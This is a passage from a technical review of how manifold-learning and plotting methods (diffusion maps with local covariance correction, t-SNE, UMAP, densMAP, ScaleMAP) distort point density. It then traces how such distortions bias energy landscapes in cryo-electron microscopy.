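which bend the square into the shape of a mushroom and make the points ten times as dense at one corner as at the opposite one. For each point they ran 200 short random simulations, which spread out by about a tenth of the square's side. That required 400,000 extra measurements for 2,000 points.

With the corrected distances, the eigenvalues matched those of a square, and each of the two leading coordinates depended on just one of the original variables. Ordinary diffusion maps mixed the variables, with or without the density normalisation. In a second test, with the square mapped onto part of a sphere and 1,000 simulations per point, the method again recovered the variables.

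The plotted points were still too dense near the edges because the coordinates, $\cos \pi x_1$ and $\cos \pi x_2$, level off at the boundary, as they do for a half turn of the horse. Bursts correct the distortion from the measurement map but not the distortion from the embedding step. Counting neighbours using the corrected distances is therefore a better way to estimate density than counting points on the plot.

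The correction can also recover a variable that diffusion maps would hide, such as the ball's depth in a square region of the turntable seen from a low angle. Equal bursts in both directions restore the square, so depth is again one of the first two coordinates.

Two cameras that gave different distances before the correction should give the same distances after it. *Nonlinear Intrinsic Variables and State Reconstruction in Multiscale Simulations* (2013) derives this invariance for smooth measurement maps that do not give distinct states the same measurements. It estimates each covariance from a short stretch of a time series instead of from restarted simulations. It also suggests checking how many directions the bursts spread in. If the number is the same everywhere, it is a plausible dimension for the underlying variable. If it drops in places, the measurements may be missing something.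 The ball seen from table level would fail this check at the far left and right, where a small turn leaves the picture almost unchanged.

### Noise and later versions

With one underlying variable, a burst of 200 measurements gives the local stretch to within about 5%, and a burst of 1,000 to within about 2%, if the measurements contain no other noise. Camera noise is a bigger problem because it widens every burst, the narrow ones most. If the camera is at 10 degrees and noise adds as much variance along the path as the burst has at the sides, the estimated stretch is 41% too large at the sides but only about 1.5% too large at the front. The correction then reduces the false density ratio from 5.8 to about 1.4 but doesn't remove the peaks.

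*Intrinsic Isometric Manifold Learning with Application to Localization* (2018) attributes this fragility to working locally. A burst has to be small enough for the measurement map to be nearly linear across it, and noise easily swamps small bursts. The paper's method fits the metrics at all the points together and requires them to vary smoothly along the manifold, so neighbouring bursts can help correct the estimate from a badly measured one. Smoothness is an additional assumption, and imposing it could blur a place where the stretch changes abruptly, such as the point where a new face of a turning cube comes into view.

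*Connecting Dots* (2018) provides theory for empirical intrinsic geometry, a family of methods that use local covariance matrices to correct the deformation of a manifold. It also shows that even when the analyst can observe the manifold directly and has no deformation to correct, local covariance improves the estimate of geodesic distance from straight-line distance, because it contains information about how the surface bends.

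*Wasserstein Mahalanobis Distances for Recovering Latent Geometry* (Wang, Li and Moosmüller, 2026) combines bursts with Wasserstein distance. The method replaces the difference between two lists of pixel values with a map of where each bit of brightness should move, and computes the covariance of these maps over a burst. For a spot that keeps its shape, each map is a displacement, so the method divides the spot's displacement by the spread of displacements in the burst. This would remove both the saturation and the foreshortening.

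Their main theorem covers Gaussian distributions with a common covariance that pass through an unknown smooth transformation. For these distributions, the new distance matches the burst-corrected distance between the transformed centres, exactly if the transformation is linear (with or without a shift) and approximately otherwise. Their numerical experiments confirm this. Photographs of solid objects are a harder case that the theorem doesn't cover, because a turning object hides some of its surface and reveals more, so no smooth transformation of one picture produces the other.

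### When the bursts are unequal

All of this assumes that the bursts are equally wide everywhere in the underlying variable. Singer and Coifman start from a more general model, in which the width $b(\theta)$ of the random movements may depend on the state. They then relabel the variable so that the width becomes 1 everywhere. This is mathematically harmless, but the method then recovers the relabelled variable. They acknowledge this when they define their coordinates as unique only up to a relabelling of each variable.

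To see the effect on density, let $p(\theta)$ be the true density of photographs per unit of angle. A small turn $d\theta$ gets the corrected length $d\theta/b(\theta)$, so the corrected density is

$$q_{\text{corrected}}(\theta) = p(\theta)\,b(\theta)$$

The correction makes states with wide bursts look more common than they are. Suppose a loose bearing makes the movements twice as wide when the ball is at the front or back as when it is at the sides. On a steady turntable seen from 30 degrees, the uncorrected loop has two false peaks at the sides, each twice as high as the lowest density. The corrected loop has two false peaks of the same relative height at the front and back.

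The two-camera check can't detect this error. The bearing widens the bursts in both cameras by the same factor, so both give the same wrong density at the same angles.

With several variables, the widths can also differ between variables. *Unsupervised Detection of Sub-Territories of the Subthalamic Nucleus During DBS Surgery* (2022), a study of recordings made during deep brain stimulation surgery, works out the linear case. If the small movements of the underlying variables have covariance $\Lambda$, the method recovers distances weighted by $\Lambda^{-1}$, so a variable that fluctuates widely within each burst contributes little to the distance. The study uses this weighting to suppress nuisance variables. Under its assumptions, they contribute almost nothing to the corrected distance, which then reflects the variables of interest.

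The meaning of the corrected density therefore depends on where the bursts come from. One shortcut, using each photograph's ten nearest neighbours in the existing data as its burst, would remove real peaks along with false ones, as linking each point to a fixed number of neighbours does. On a loop, the ten neighbours are close together wherever the photographs are dense, so dividing by their spread evens out the density whatever caused it. Singer and Coifman describe their method as a way of making the density uniform.

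Taking the burst from consecutive frames of a film has the same effect. If a table turns smoothly but slows down at some angles, the frames taken within a tenth of a second cover an arc proportional to its speed, while the share of frames per degree is inversely proportional to it. These cancel, so the corrected loop is even however long the table spends at each angle. A motor that nudges the table by the same small angle at every position, however long the table stays there, would avoid this.

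## How t-SNE and UMAP even out density

t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) and UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) are the two most popular methods for plotting high-dimensional data. Both are designed to scale the distances around each point by how far away its nearest neighbours are, which evens out density. Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced t-SNE in 2008, and Leland McInnes and colleagues introduced UMAP in 2018. Biologists often use these methods to plot cells by gene activity. On the plots, a tight group of nearly identical cells can look just like a loose group of very different ones.

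t-SNE and UMAP start by giving each pair of neighbouring data points a weight, with closer pairs getting higher weights. They then move the points on the plot until weights computed from the plotted distances match the original weights as closely as possible. The first step removes most of the information about density.

### A separate bandwidth for every point

Seen from point $i$, t-SNE gives point $j$ the weight

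$$p_{j|i} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}^2/\sigma_i^2}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}^2/\sigma_i^2}}$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between them in the data. The bandwidth $\sigma_i$ sets how far point $i$'s neighbourhood reaches, and it differs from point to point. The user chooses an effective number of neighbours, the perplexity, and the algorithm adjusts each $\sigma_i$ until the weights around that point match it. Formally, the perplexity is $2^{H_i}$, where $H_i = -\sum_j p_{j|i}\log_2 p_{j|i}$ is the entropy of the weights. If ten neighbours share the weight equally, the perplexity is ten.

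Suppose a point has three neighbours, at distances 1, 2 and 3. A bandwidth of 2 gives them weights of 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08, and a perplexity of about 2.4. A second point has neighbours ten times as far away, at distances 10, 20 and 30. To reach the same perplexity, the algorithm gives it a bandwidth of 20, and the weights are again 0.62, 0.29 and 0.08. With a bandwidth of 2, nearly all the weight would have gone to the nearest neighbour. Adjusting the bandwidth lets the method describe sparse neighbourhoods as fully as crowded ones.

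UMAP uses a different formula:

$$\mu_{ij} = e^{-(d_{ij}-\rho_i)/\sigma_i}$$

Here $\rho_i$ is the distance to the nearest neighbour, so that neighbour always has weight 1. The algorithm sets $\sigma_i$ so that the weights of the $k$ nearest neighbours add up to $\log_2 k$. With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 1, 0.41 and 0.17. The weights are the same at distances 10, 20 and 30, because $\sigma_i$ grows from 1.13 to 11.3.

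This rescaling is based on the assumption, stated in the umap-learn documentation page *Better Preserving Local Density with DensMAP*, that the data are uniformly distributed on some manifold. If so, points can look crowded only where the chosen distance is too short, and rescaling the distance corrects this.

### Two clusters, one ten times wider

Suppose two clusters of 1,000 points each are far apart, and the second is a copy of the first, enlarged ten times. Every distance in the second is ten times as long and every bandwidth is ten times as wide, so the weights are identical. *Assessing Single-Cell Transcriptomic Variability through Density-Preserving Data Visualization* (Narayan, Berger and Cho, 2021) gives the general argument that enlarging a dataset leaves the weights of both methods unchanged, and that the second step receives only the weights. The same reasoning applies when only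 one cluster is enlarged, as long as its points have no neighbours outside it.

On the plot, the methods use the same bandwidth everywhere, so a plotted distance of $r$ always gets the same weight. In t-SNE, that weight is proportional to $1/(1+r^2)$. Two clusters with the same internal weights therefore end up about the same width. If the original clusters were two-dimensional, one was a hundred times as dense as the other, but the plot doesn't show this difference.

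The plotted size of a cluster depends mainly on how many points it has. Each point gets about the same number of neighbours within the same plotted distance, so the density comes out roughly even, and a cluster with four times as many points takes up about four times the area. *ScaleMAP* (Poorna and Cicerone, 2026) tested this with artificial data. UMAP drew three X shapes at different sizes because they had different numbers of points, although their true sizes were equal. It also drew three round clusters of different true widths at the same size, because they had equal numbers of points.

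Narayan and colleagues found the same pattern in genetic data from the UK Biobank, where 94% of participants describe themselves as white. On the t-SNE and UMAP plots, the white cluster was huge and the clusters of Asian and black participants were barely visible. The area of the white cluster mostly reflects how many white people took part, though a reader could easily mistake it for a sign of far greater genetic variety. Area on such a plot is therefore a rough guide to how common a group is in the sample, while the density of points is a very poor guide to either frequency or variety.

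The horse's false peaks in density came from pixel distance, but t-SNE and UMAP lose density information even when the input distances are perfect. Suppose an overhead camera photographs a turntable that slows down in one quarter of its turn, so that half of the photographs come from that quarter. The pixel distances are right, but t-SNE or UMAP would tend to space the photographs evenly, so that quarter would fill about half of the loop. This even spacing would also remove much of the false crowding from the side view of the steadily turning horse, where UMAP's assumption of uniform density is true.

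### Adding a reward for density

Narayan and colleagues developed two methods that restore some of the lost information: den-SNE, based on t-SNE, and densMAP, based on UMAP. They measure how sparse the data are around a point by its local radius, a weighted average of the squared distances to its neighbours:

$$R(x_i) = \frac{\sum_j P_{ij}\,\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j P_{ij}}$$

The weights $P_{ij}$ are the ones the original method has already computed, made symmetric. A similar formula gives the local radius of each point on the plot. The algorithm then minimises

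$$\text{original loss} \;-\; \lambda\,\operatorname{Corr}\big(\log R_{\text{data}},\, \log R_{\text{plot}}\big)$$

so it earns a reward when points in sparse parts of the data are also in sparse parts of the plot. The user sets $\lambda$, the strength of the reward.

A correlation doesn't depend on the slope of the relation, so the reward for the two clusters is equally high whether the plot makes the wide one twice or ten times as wide as the narrow one. This flexibility is needed because, if the clusters fill 20 dimensions, the narrow one is $10^{20}$ times as dense as the wide one, and no flat plot could show that. As a result, a region twice as dense as another on a densMAP plot is probably denser in the data too, but by an unknown factor.

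Narayan and colleagues measured how well a plot preserves density by $R^2$, the share of the variation in log local radius that the plot accounts for. For 68,551 human blood cells, $R^2$ rose from 0.000 with UMAP to 0.712 with densMAP. For immune cells from lung cancer patients, it rose from 0.004 with t-SNE to 0.650 with den-SNE, and for cells from worm embryos, from 0.000 to 0.619. Changing the settings of t-SNE and UMAP didn't help.

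The methods are designed to raise a quantity close to these scores, so some of the improvement was guaranteed. A second, more independent measure counts the points within a fixed distance on the plot, as Lederman and Toader did for the horse. Its $R^2$ on the blood cells was just as high, at 0.727. But more than a quarter of the variation remains unexplained, and a single dense patch could still mislead.

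The new plots suggested that classical monocytes, a type of white blood cell, vary more than the non-classical monocytes that develop from them. Narayan and colleagues then compared local radii in the gene data of two other studies, without using a plot, and found the same difference. T cells in tumours also looked more varied than those in blood. For one kind of T cell, they checked 19 of the genes behind this difference in a separate lung cancer dataset, and 9 again varied significantly more in the tumour.

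Too strong a reward distorts the plot. On pictures of clothing, raising the reward's weight $\lambda$ from umap-learn's default of 2 to 5 produces a diffuse halo of points far from everything else. At 0.1, the plot looks much like ordinary UMAP.

### Rescaling the plot instead

Poorna and Cicerone argue that densMAP scatters points even at its default setting. UMAP pulls neighbours together and pushes other points apart. densMAP's density reward changes only the pulling step and can work against it. A point that ends up far from its neighbours may never move back, because the pull weakens with distance.

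Their alternative, ScaleMAP, has no extra reward. It takes UMAP's own loss and replaces each squared distance on the plot with

$$\tilde d_{ij}^{\,2} = \frac{\lVert y_i - y_j\rVert^2}{r_i\, r_j}$$

where $y_i$ is the plotted position of point $i$ and $r_i$ is the square root of its local radius in the data, so it is an ordinary length. This divides every displacement by the geometric mean of the lengths at its two ends. In the wide cluster, $r$ is ten times as large, so points must lie ten times as far apart to have the same effect on the loss. The cluster therefore settles at ten times the width, with its internal arrangement unchanged. Dividing by the length at only one end makes the plot fall to pieces.

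Poorna and Cicerone compared UMAP, densMAP and ScaleMAP at their default settings, averaging five runs. Each cell in the table gives the results in that order. "Neighbours kept" is the share of a point's 15 nearest neighbours in the data that are still among its 15 nearest on the plot. A point is disconnected if none of its 100 nearest neighbours in the data are among its 100 nearest on the plot.

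| Dataset | Density $R^2$ | Neighbours kept (%) | Disconnected points (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.00 / 0.60 / 0.66 | 11.9 / 7.0 / 12.9 | 0.13 / 0.49 / 0.19 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.05 / 0.58 / 0.51 | 13.3 / 7.1 / 14.3 | 0.11 / 3.48 / 0.19 |
| Mammoth (3D scan of a skeleton) | 0.00 / 0.59 / 0.39 | 70.7 / 51.0 / 68.8 | 0.00 / 0.03 / 0.00 |
| Human immune cells | 0.03 / 0.54 / 0.55 | 11.7 / 4.6 / 12.4 | 0.81 / 6.37 / 1.12 |
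| Bone-marrow cells (flow cytometry) | 0.20 / 0.68 / 0.80 | 11.4 / 3.1 / 15.0 | 2.08 / 6.13 / 1.35 |

densMAP restores density but loses many neighbours, while ScaleMAP mostly restores density without that loss. The main exception is the mammoth, where densMAP scores much higher on density. By default, ScaleMAP runs 800 rounds of optimisation and densMAP runs 400, but the extra rounds don't explain the difference. densMAP still disconnected 2.60% of the clothing pictures with 800 rounds, while ScaleMAP disconnected 0.23% with only 200.

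Narayan and colleagues had reported that their methods largely matched or improved on t-SNE and UMAP in other respects. The results disagree partly because Narayan's group tested whether a classifier could still recognise a cell's type from its position and whether pairwise distances were preserved, and a cell can lose all its nearest neighbours without leaving its cluster. But Poorna and Cicerone also found that densMAP mixed cell types more. Of the immune cells whose nearest neighbours all shared their label in the data, 48% had a neighbour with another label on the densMAP plot, compared with 37% for UMAP and 34% for ScaleMAP.

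ScaleMAP gives each point a single radius, so it can't represent a neighbourhood that is long in one direction and narrow in another. On artificial data shaped like beads on a string, it squashed the structure at right angles to the string. A two-dimensional plot also can't preserve the ratios of both widths and densities unless the data are two-dimensional. If one cluster is drawn ten times as wide as another with the same number of points, it is a hundred times less dense on the plot, whatever their density ratio was in the data.

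### False gaps

t-SNE and UMAP can also split a continuous region into pieces, which a reader may take for separate kinds of thing. Saidi, Hickok and colleagues (2025), in *EmbedOR*, try to prevent this by changing the distance. They link each point to its 15 nearest neighbours and compute a curvature for every link. If the two ends share their neighbours, the curvature is +1. If the neighbourhoods at the two ends are separate and unconnected, so that the link is a bottleneck, it can be as low as −2. The method lengthens links with low curvature and measures distance along the shortest path, so paths avoid accidental bridges between clusters.

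On a rolled-up sheet with added noise, EmbedOR's plotted distances had a rank correlation of 0.92 with the geodesic distances on the clean sheet, compared with 0.84 for UMAP and 0.78 for t-SNE. EmbedOR did better even though Saidi and colleagues had searched for the best settings for the other two. On a branching tree, UMAP did better than EmbedOR, with a correlation of 0.92 compared with 0.81.

EmbedOR doesn't restore density, however. Scaling up one of the two clusters tenfold makes every path in it ten times as long but leaves its links and their curvatures unchanged. EmbedOR then chooses a bandwidth for each point to match a fixed perplexity, as t-SNE does, which cancels the factor of ten. The rank correlation can still be high because it depends on the order of the distances but not on their spacing.

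### The dispute over single-cell maps

Single-cell biologists disagree about how much these distortions matter. In *The specious art of single-cell genomics*, Chari and Pachter (2023) conclude that t-SNE and UMAP plots are counter-productive for exploring data. In several datasets, they compared each cell's 30 nearest neighbours in the gene data with its 30 nearest on the plot. The average Jaccard distance, the share of cells on either list that are not on both, was above 0.7. At a distance of 0.7, a cell keeps 46% of its neighbours.

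Another of their tests bears directly on density. In data from mouse embryos, they found more than 2.5 million groups of three to eight cells in which all the cells were about equally far apart, either all close together or all distant. UMAP scattered the close groups and the distant groups in the same way. The separate bandwidths should have this effect, but the reduction to two dimensions may also contribute, because at most three points in a plane can all be equally far apart.

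Chari and Pachter also drew density contours for embryos grown inside and outside the uterus on a shared plot. With 5 neighbours per cell, some populations seemed to exist in only one condition. With 50, these populations merged into contours that both conditions shared. Comparing two densities at the same place is safe only if that place represents a single cell state, and a plot that loses most of the cells' original neighbours does not ensure this.

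"The Specious Art of Single-Cell Genomics" describes a neural network trained to arrange cells in any chosen outline, such as an elephant's, while preserving the distances between them. The elephant plot matched the data's distances between cell types about as well as t-SNE and UMAP did, and it was better at showing varied cell types as more spread out than uniform ones.

Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced these scores but rejected the conclusion, because both scores measure distances. They added measures of neighbours and clusters. A classifier that used only a cell's neighbours on the plot identified its type correctly more than 90% of the time with t-SNE and UMAP, and less than 62% of the time with the elephant or a plain PCA plot. The type labels came from earlier clustering of the same data, which could have favoured methods that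 show clusters. They therefore also simulated cells with known types, and again only t-SNE and UMAP separated the types.

This convincingly answers the claim that the plots are arbitrary. The two sides hardly disagree about individual neighbours. Lause and colleagues found that every method kept fewer than 40% of each point's ten nearest neighbours, but argue that the replacements usually come from nearby.

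The reply by Lause and colleagues doesn't address the elephant-shaped plot's better score on spread, because none of the measures it adds tests whether a varied cell type looks varied. One of these measures, the silhouette coefficient, is higher when cell types form compact, well-separated clusters, and t-SNE and UMAP scored much higher on it than the original gene data. Lause and colleagues take this as a sign that distances in thousands of dimensions are unreliable and perhaps not worth preserving, but the plots would also score higher if they exaggerated the gaps between types. The simulation can't show which explanation is right for cells that change gradually, because its cells came in distinct types.

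Both papers advise against quantitative analysis of two-dimensional plots. A survey by de Bodt and colleagues, which Kobak also co-wrote, agrees and recommends running clustering or regression on higher-dimensional data. It advises researchers to leave tick marks off t-SNE and UMAP plots, since ticks suggest that distances can be measured, and to report the share of neighbours preserved if a plot matters to their argument. It also warns that a child with parents from two continents may appear inside one genetic cluster instead of between the two. The remaining disagreement is about exploration. Lause and colleagues recommend the plots as a source of hypotheses, while Chari and Pachter would prefer figures made for one question at a time.

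### Faithful to which distance?

The density scores in these studies measure how faithful a plot is to its input distances, which depend on how the data were prepared. For the blood cells, Narayan and colleagues scaled the gene counts, took logarithms and kept 50 principal components, which held 9.7% of the total variance. Much of the rest may have been noise, but the $R^2$ of 0.712 measures agreement only with local radii in those 50 components. Preparing the data differently could make other cells look varied.

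Sidarta-Oliveira, Domingos and Velloso examined 68 datasets in *TopoMetry systematically learns and evaluates the latent geometry of single-cell data* and found that PCA kept only about 36% of the variance on average. They also found that plots made after PCA were among the least faithful to the neighbour relations in the full gene data, and that their own method did better. But those relations also depend on the choice of distance, and the journal asked for more rigorous validation against established ground truths in its assessment.

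Poorna and Cicerone's ScaleMAP plot of immune cells shows thin strands of points between monocytes and neutrophils and between B cells and T cells, which UMAP hides. They confirmed that the cells in these strands are connected in the input data, a 50-dimensional latent space from an earlier model, and interpret the strands as traces of shared development. However, points between cell types also appear when an instrument reads two cells as one. A faithful plot would show both kinds of strand, so telling them apart requires other evidence, such as a direct check for doubled cells.

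One of their benchmarks consists of photographs of 20 objects on a turntable, taken every five degrees. Every angle is equally common, so any unevenness in density along an object's loop comes from the pixel distances. ScaleMAP scores 0.61 for density on these pictures, densMAP 0.66 and UMAP 0.09. Some of the density variation that ScaleMAP and densMAP preserve is between objects, and the rest is false crowding like that in the horse example. UMAP could therefore give the most accurate plot of how often each angle occurs, despite having the lowest score.

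## When density is read as energy in images of molecules

In cryo-electron microscopy, false crowding in an embedding can lead to false energy estimates, because researchers convert the density of points into energy. They freeze a thin film of solution so fast that each molecule keeps roughly the shape it had, then pass an electron beam through the film. The beam produces one image of each molecule, a flat projection from an unknown direction, with noise often more than ten times as strong as the signal. A dataset can contain hundreds of thousands of these images. If researchers can tell which shape each image shows, they can count how often the molecule took each shape.

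### From density to energy

At thermal equilibrium, a state with free energy $F$ occurs with a probability $p$ proportional to $e^{-F/k_BT}$. Boltzmann inversion runs this backwards: apart from a constant, $F = -k_BT\ln p$. An analyst who reads the density off an embedding has $q = p/s$ instead of $p$, where $s$ is the local stretch, and therefore gets

$$F_{\text{plot}} = -k_BT\ln\frac{p}{s} = F + k_BT\ln s$$

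The energy landscape has a false valley wherever the image changes slowly. A twofold difference in stretch produces a false energy difference of 0.69 $k_BT$. The ball seen from 10 degrees has a 5.8-fold difference in stretch, which produces a false energy difference of about 1.75 $k_BT$.

An error of 1.75 $k_BT$ matters for low barriers but hardly at all for deep valleys. *A Bayesian approach for extracting free energy profiles from cryo-electron microscopy experiments* (Giraldo-Barreto, Ortiz and colleagues, 2021) reports barriers of a couple of $k_BT$ in a membrane channel, which an error of this size could hide or create. The whole energy range of a landscape is much larger. *Retrieving functional pathways of biomolecules from single-particle snapshots* (Dashti, Mashayekhi and colleagues, 2020) points out that a state seen once among $N$ images lies up to $k_BT\ln N$ above the most common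 state, which is 12.6 $k_BT$ for one of the paper's datasets of 293,619 images.

An error of 1.75 $k_BT$ also requires part of the molecule to swing through a wide arc. For a swing of only 20 degrees, seen from 10 degrees above its plane, the error is 0.06 $k_BT$ if the arc starts at the front, where the motion runs straight across the image, and 0.78 $k_BT$ if it ends at the side.

Comparing the floors of two valleys is riskier than comparing their total populations. Suppose two valleys hold equal numbers of molecules, but the embedding stretches one of them only half as much. That valley is half as wide on the plot and twice as dense, so its floor looks 0.69 $k_BT$ lower. Adding up the molecules in each valley still gives equal free energies, because stretching the axis between two points doesn't change the fraction of molecules between them. The top of a barrier is a single point, so its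 height can't be summed in this way and depends on the axis, even when the axis is a physical one. Profiles of the same molecules per degree and per nanometre can have different barriers and both be correct.

### Landscapes from diffusion maps

In 2014, Dashti's group published an energy landscape of the yeast ribosome, the machine that builds proteins. Slides by co-author Joachim Frank, posted by the microscopy centre NRAMM, describe about 850,000 usable images, with 5,000 in one selected viewing direction, and 50 states along a closed triangular path. The method, now called ManifoldEM, sorts the images by viewing direction, runs diffusion maps on each group and combines the results. The landscape's axes therefore come from pixel distances between projections, adjusted for the microscope's effect on each image.

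The 2020 study applied the method to the ryanodine receptor, a calcium channel in muscle. It used 791,956 images of molecules, some with calcium, ATP and caffeine and some without, in 1,117 viewing directions. Dashti and colleagues partly address the question of scale by noting that one can describe a bending arm by the angle at the elbow or by the distance from hand to shoulder. They write that both measures show the same movement, "but not necessarily at the same local rate of change".

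Dashti and colleagues also point out that each bin of the landscape may contain an unknown number of states that the method cannot tell apart, and that this number can vary between bins. Uneven stretch makes it vary, because a bin of fixed size covers more of the motion where the images change slowly. They assume that the real energy differences are much larger than this effect, which they describe as common practice. This assumption is reasonable for deep valleys but not for barriers of one or two $k_BT$.

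One of their calculations makes the error worse. To find where the molecules most probably bind, they multiply the share of unbound molecules in each bin by the share of bound ones. The same stretch distorts both shares, so a twofold difference in stretch between two bins becomes a fourfold difference in the product.

Simulations confirm that the choice of distance metric matters. In *Beyond ManifoldEM*, Seitz, Frank and Schwander (2023) turned each arm of Hsp90, a protein with two arms in a V, in 20 equal steps to make 400 shapes. They embedded the shapes as lists of atomic coordinates, as three-dimensional density maps and as projections. The atomic coordinates gave nearly the same result as an even grid of angles, while the density maps and projections gave distorted versions of it. Seitz, Frank and Schwander attribute the distortion to the change of metric.

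An earlier test, in *Recovery of Conformational Continuum From Single-Particle Cryo-EM Images* (Seitz, Acosta-Reyes and colleagues, 2022), used the same protein with known, uneven populations. The images were simulated from 126 directions, with realistic noise and microscope effects. In the three directions compared in detail, the original ManifoldEM produced populations that bore little resemblance to the true ones, especially near the ends of each motion. Its movies also seemed to slow down there, a sign that equal steps along its axes were not equal changes in shape.

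Their replacement, ESPER, takes the inverse cosine of each coordinate and counts the images in regions of equal area. Its combined populations were close to the true ones except at the corners of the landscape. The inverse cosine undoes the crowding that diffusion maps cause at the ends of an open curve, but the result measures pixel length rather than angle, so any unevenness from the projection remains. Since the populations were mostly accurate, this unevenness was probably small for these two motions, at least after Seitz and colleagues had left out the directions in which the expected curve fitted poorly.

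They also reanalysed the ribosome images from 2014. In the direction they examined, the first two coordinates formed a parabola, which they interpreted as one motion plotted against its own second cosine rather than two motions. This casts doubt on the movement along the base of the triangular path. Frank is an author of both studies. His group had already noticed anomalies in experimental results but could not trace the cause until they simulated data with known answers.

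### Density maps and neural networks

In *CowScape*, Lambrecht, Kröpelin and colleagues (2024) compare three-dimensional maps instead of projections. They sort the images into tens or hundreds of classes, reconstruct a map from each class, and use the first two principal components of these maps as axes. They weight each map by the number of images in its class, smooth these weights with a Gaussian kernel to get a density, and convert the density to energy by Boltzmann inversion.

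The distance here is the voxel-by-voxel Euclidean distance between maps, and the main text does not discuss how it affects the energies. Like the Euclidean distance between the simulated ATP synthase maps, it avoids foreshortening but levels off once a moving part no longer overlaps its old position. The resulting path is curved, and projecting it onto two principal components flattens part of it. If the first component follows a cosine along the motion, as the first diffusion coordinate does, the point a twentieth of the way along appears 1.9 $k_BT$ lower in energy than the middle. Smoothing would reduce this difference but could also fill in real energy valleys.

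CryoDRGN, a neural network, represents the shape of the molecule in each image by a vector in a latent space. The Euclidean distance between these vectors has no fixed relation to how far the atoms move, because the network can stretch the space and compensate when it decodes. Training also pulls the distribution of the vectors towards a standard normal distribution, regardless of the molecule's energies.

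In *Energy landscapes from cryo-EM snapshots* (2023), Dsouza, Mashayekhi and colleagues tested cryoDRGN and three other methods on three million simulated images of a ribosome-like object. The object's energy landscape had 12 valleys of different depths on a three-by-four grid. In each method's output, they found the centre of each valley's images and counted how many images were closest to their own valley's centre. The share was 77.6% for ManifoldEM, 61.2% for cryoDRGN, 51.3% for cryoSPARC's variability analysis and 17.5% for RELION's multi-body refinement, compared with about 8% for guessing.

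The score measures how badly a method mixes the valleys, but it doesn't test energy. An embedding could spread one valley over three times the area of another and still score 100% if the valleys stayed well apart. Dsouza and colleagues, who belong to the group that developed ManifoldEM, drew an energy landscape only for that method and judged that it closely resembled the true one, including the relative depths of the valleys.

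This seems to conflict with the poor populations that ManifoldEM gave for Hsp90. But the benchmark was easier, because its images had as much signal as noise and the method was given the true orientation of each one. Its landscape also combined all the viewing directions, while the poor Hsp90 results came from single directions. The benchmark therefore shows that the method can work on clean data, but gives less reason to trust a small barrier found in experimental data.

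### Estimating the populations of physical shapes

Another approach starts from known molecular structures and estimates how probable each one is, given the images. Giraldo-Barreto and colleagues choose a path of structures from one shape to another, with a coordinate $u$ running from 0 to 1. They calculate how probable each image would be if the molecule had each shape on the path, averaging over the unknown orientation. They then look for the energy profiles that best explain all the images together, which also gives an uncertainty at each point.

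Pixel differences still help to identify the shape, but they no longer set the length of the axis. The formula for the density explicitly includes the path's own stretch, which is the distance the atoms move per unit of $u$. If neighbouring structures are twice as far apart in one part of the path, the energy profile there is 0.69 $k_BT$ too low when the density is meant to be per unit of atomic movement. This is easy to correct, because the analyst chose the structures and can measure the gaps between them.

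In their simplest test, one arm of Hsp90 turned through 20 shapes in one-degree steps. They generated about 13,300 images with a known energy profile and signals between a tenth and a thousandth as strong as the noise. They found that the method could recover energy profiles under realistic conditions, and that its success depended mainly on signal strength and how accurately they knew the orientations. When they applied the method to real images of the channel TMEM16F, the most probable shape was the known calcium-bound one, and one of two other stable states matched the calcium-free shape.

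The method needs a path in advance. Tang, Silva-Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *Ensemble reweighting using Cryo-EM particles*, remove this requirement by starting from a collection of simulated structures and adjusting their weights to fit the images. An analyst can choose a coordinate afterwards and calculate the energy along it. They first tested this on 10,000 points from three overlapping clouds with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, deliberately including misplaced candidate centres and more candidates than clouds. With synthetic images of a peptide that folds and unfolds, reweighting recovered the underlying populations. It can't give weight to a shape that the simulation never produced.

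Slow changes in the image still cause trouble, but they now cause uncertainty instead of a false valley. If two structures give almost the same images, moving weight from one to the other hardly changes the fit. Mattingly, Evans and Cossio (2026), in *Measurement-limited learning of conformational heterogeneity in cryo-electron microscopy*, calculated how far apart the structures should be. For a single coordinate of length $L$, measured with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the most informative spacing from $N$ measurements is about

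$$\Delta^* \approx \pi\sigma\left[\ln\left(\frac{\sqrt{2}\,\pi N\sigma}{e\,\beta L}\right)\right]^{-1/2}$$

where $\beta$ describes the prior assumption about the weights. With $L = 40\sigma$ and $\beta = 1$, this gives 1.6$\sigma$ for a thousand measurements and still nearly 1.0$\sigma$ for a million. More data therefore help only slowly. Where the local stretch is half as large, the same image noise hides twice as much motion, so the structures should be about twice as far apart.

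A grid that is too fine can produce false energy barriers. In a test with a smooth, single-peaked distribution and a thousand measurements, the best fit on a fine grid put all the weight on a few scattered points, and many other sets of points fitted almost as well. Boltzmann inversion would turn such a fit into a row of separate energy valleys.

Mattingly and colleagues also applied their criterion to simulated shapes of an RNA molecule. With few images, nearly all the available information concerned the difference between open and closed shapes. Finer divisions became worthwhile at about 10,000 images. A typical experiment collects a million images, of which roughly 10,000 remain after quality control, so many experiments may support only a coarse landscape.

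### Noise, missing views and preparation

Noise can bias population estimates even on a perfect axis. In their 2025 preprint *Counting particles could give wrong probabilities in Cryo-Electron Microscopy*, Evans, Dingeldein and colleagues warn against assigning each image to its most likely structure and counting the results. Suppose that 80% of molecules are in state A and 20% in state B, and that noise causes a fifth of the images of each state to be assigned to the other. The counts are then 68% and 32%, and the inferred energy difference falls from 1.39 to 0.75 $k_BT$. Someone who knows the error rate can recover the true shares, and modelling all the images together does something similar. *Counting particles in cryo-electron microscopy may result in incorrect population estimates* (2026) also finds such statistical methods more resilient to noise than counting.

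This error is separate from uneven stretch, which would remain in noiseless images with every shape correctly ordered. Collecting more images removes neither.

Missing views mainly hide motions. If most molecules lie with the motion pointing along the beam, the motion is foreshortened and barely shows in the images. Estimated populations can also be wrong if a molecule's shape affects how it settles in the film, because some shapes are over-represented in the views the analyst uses.

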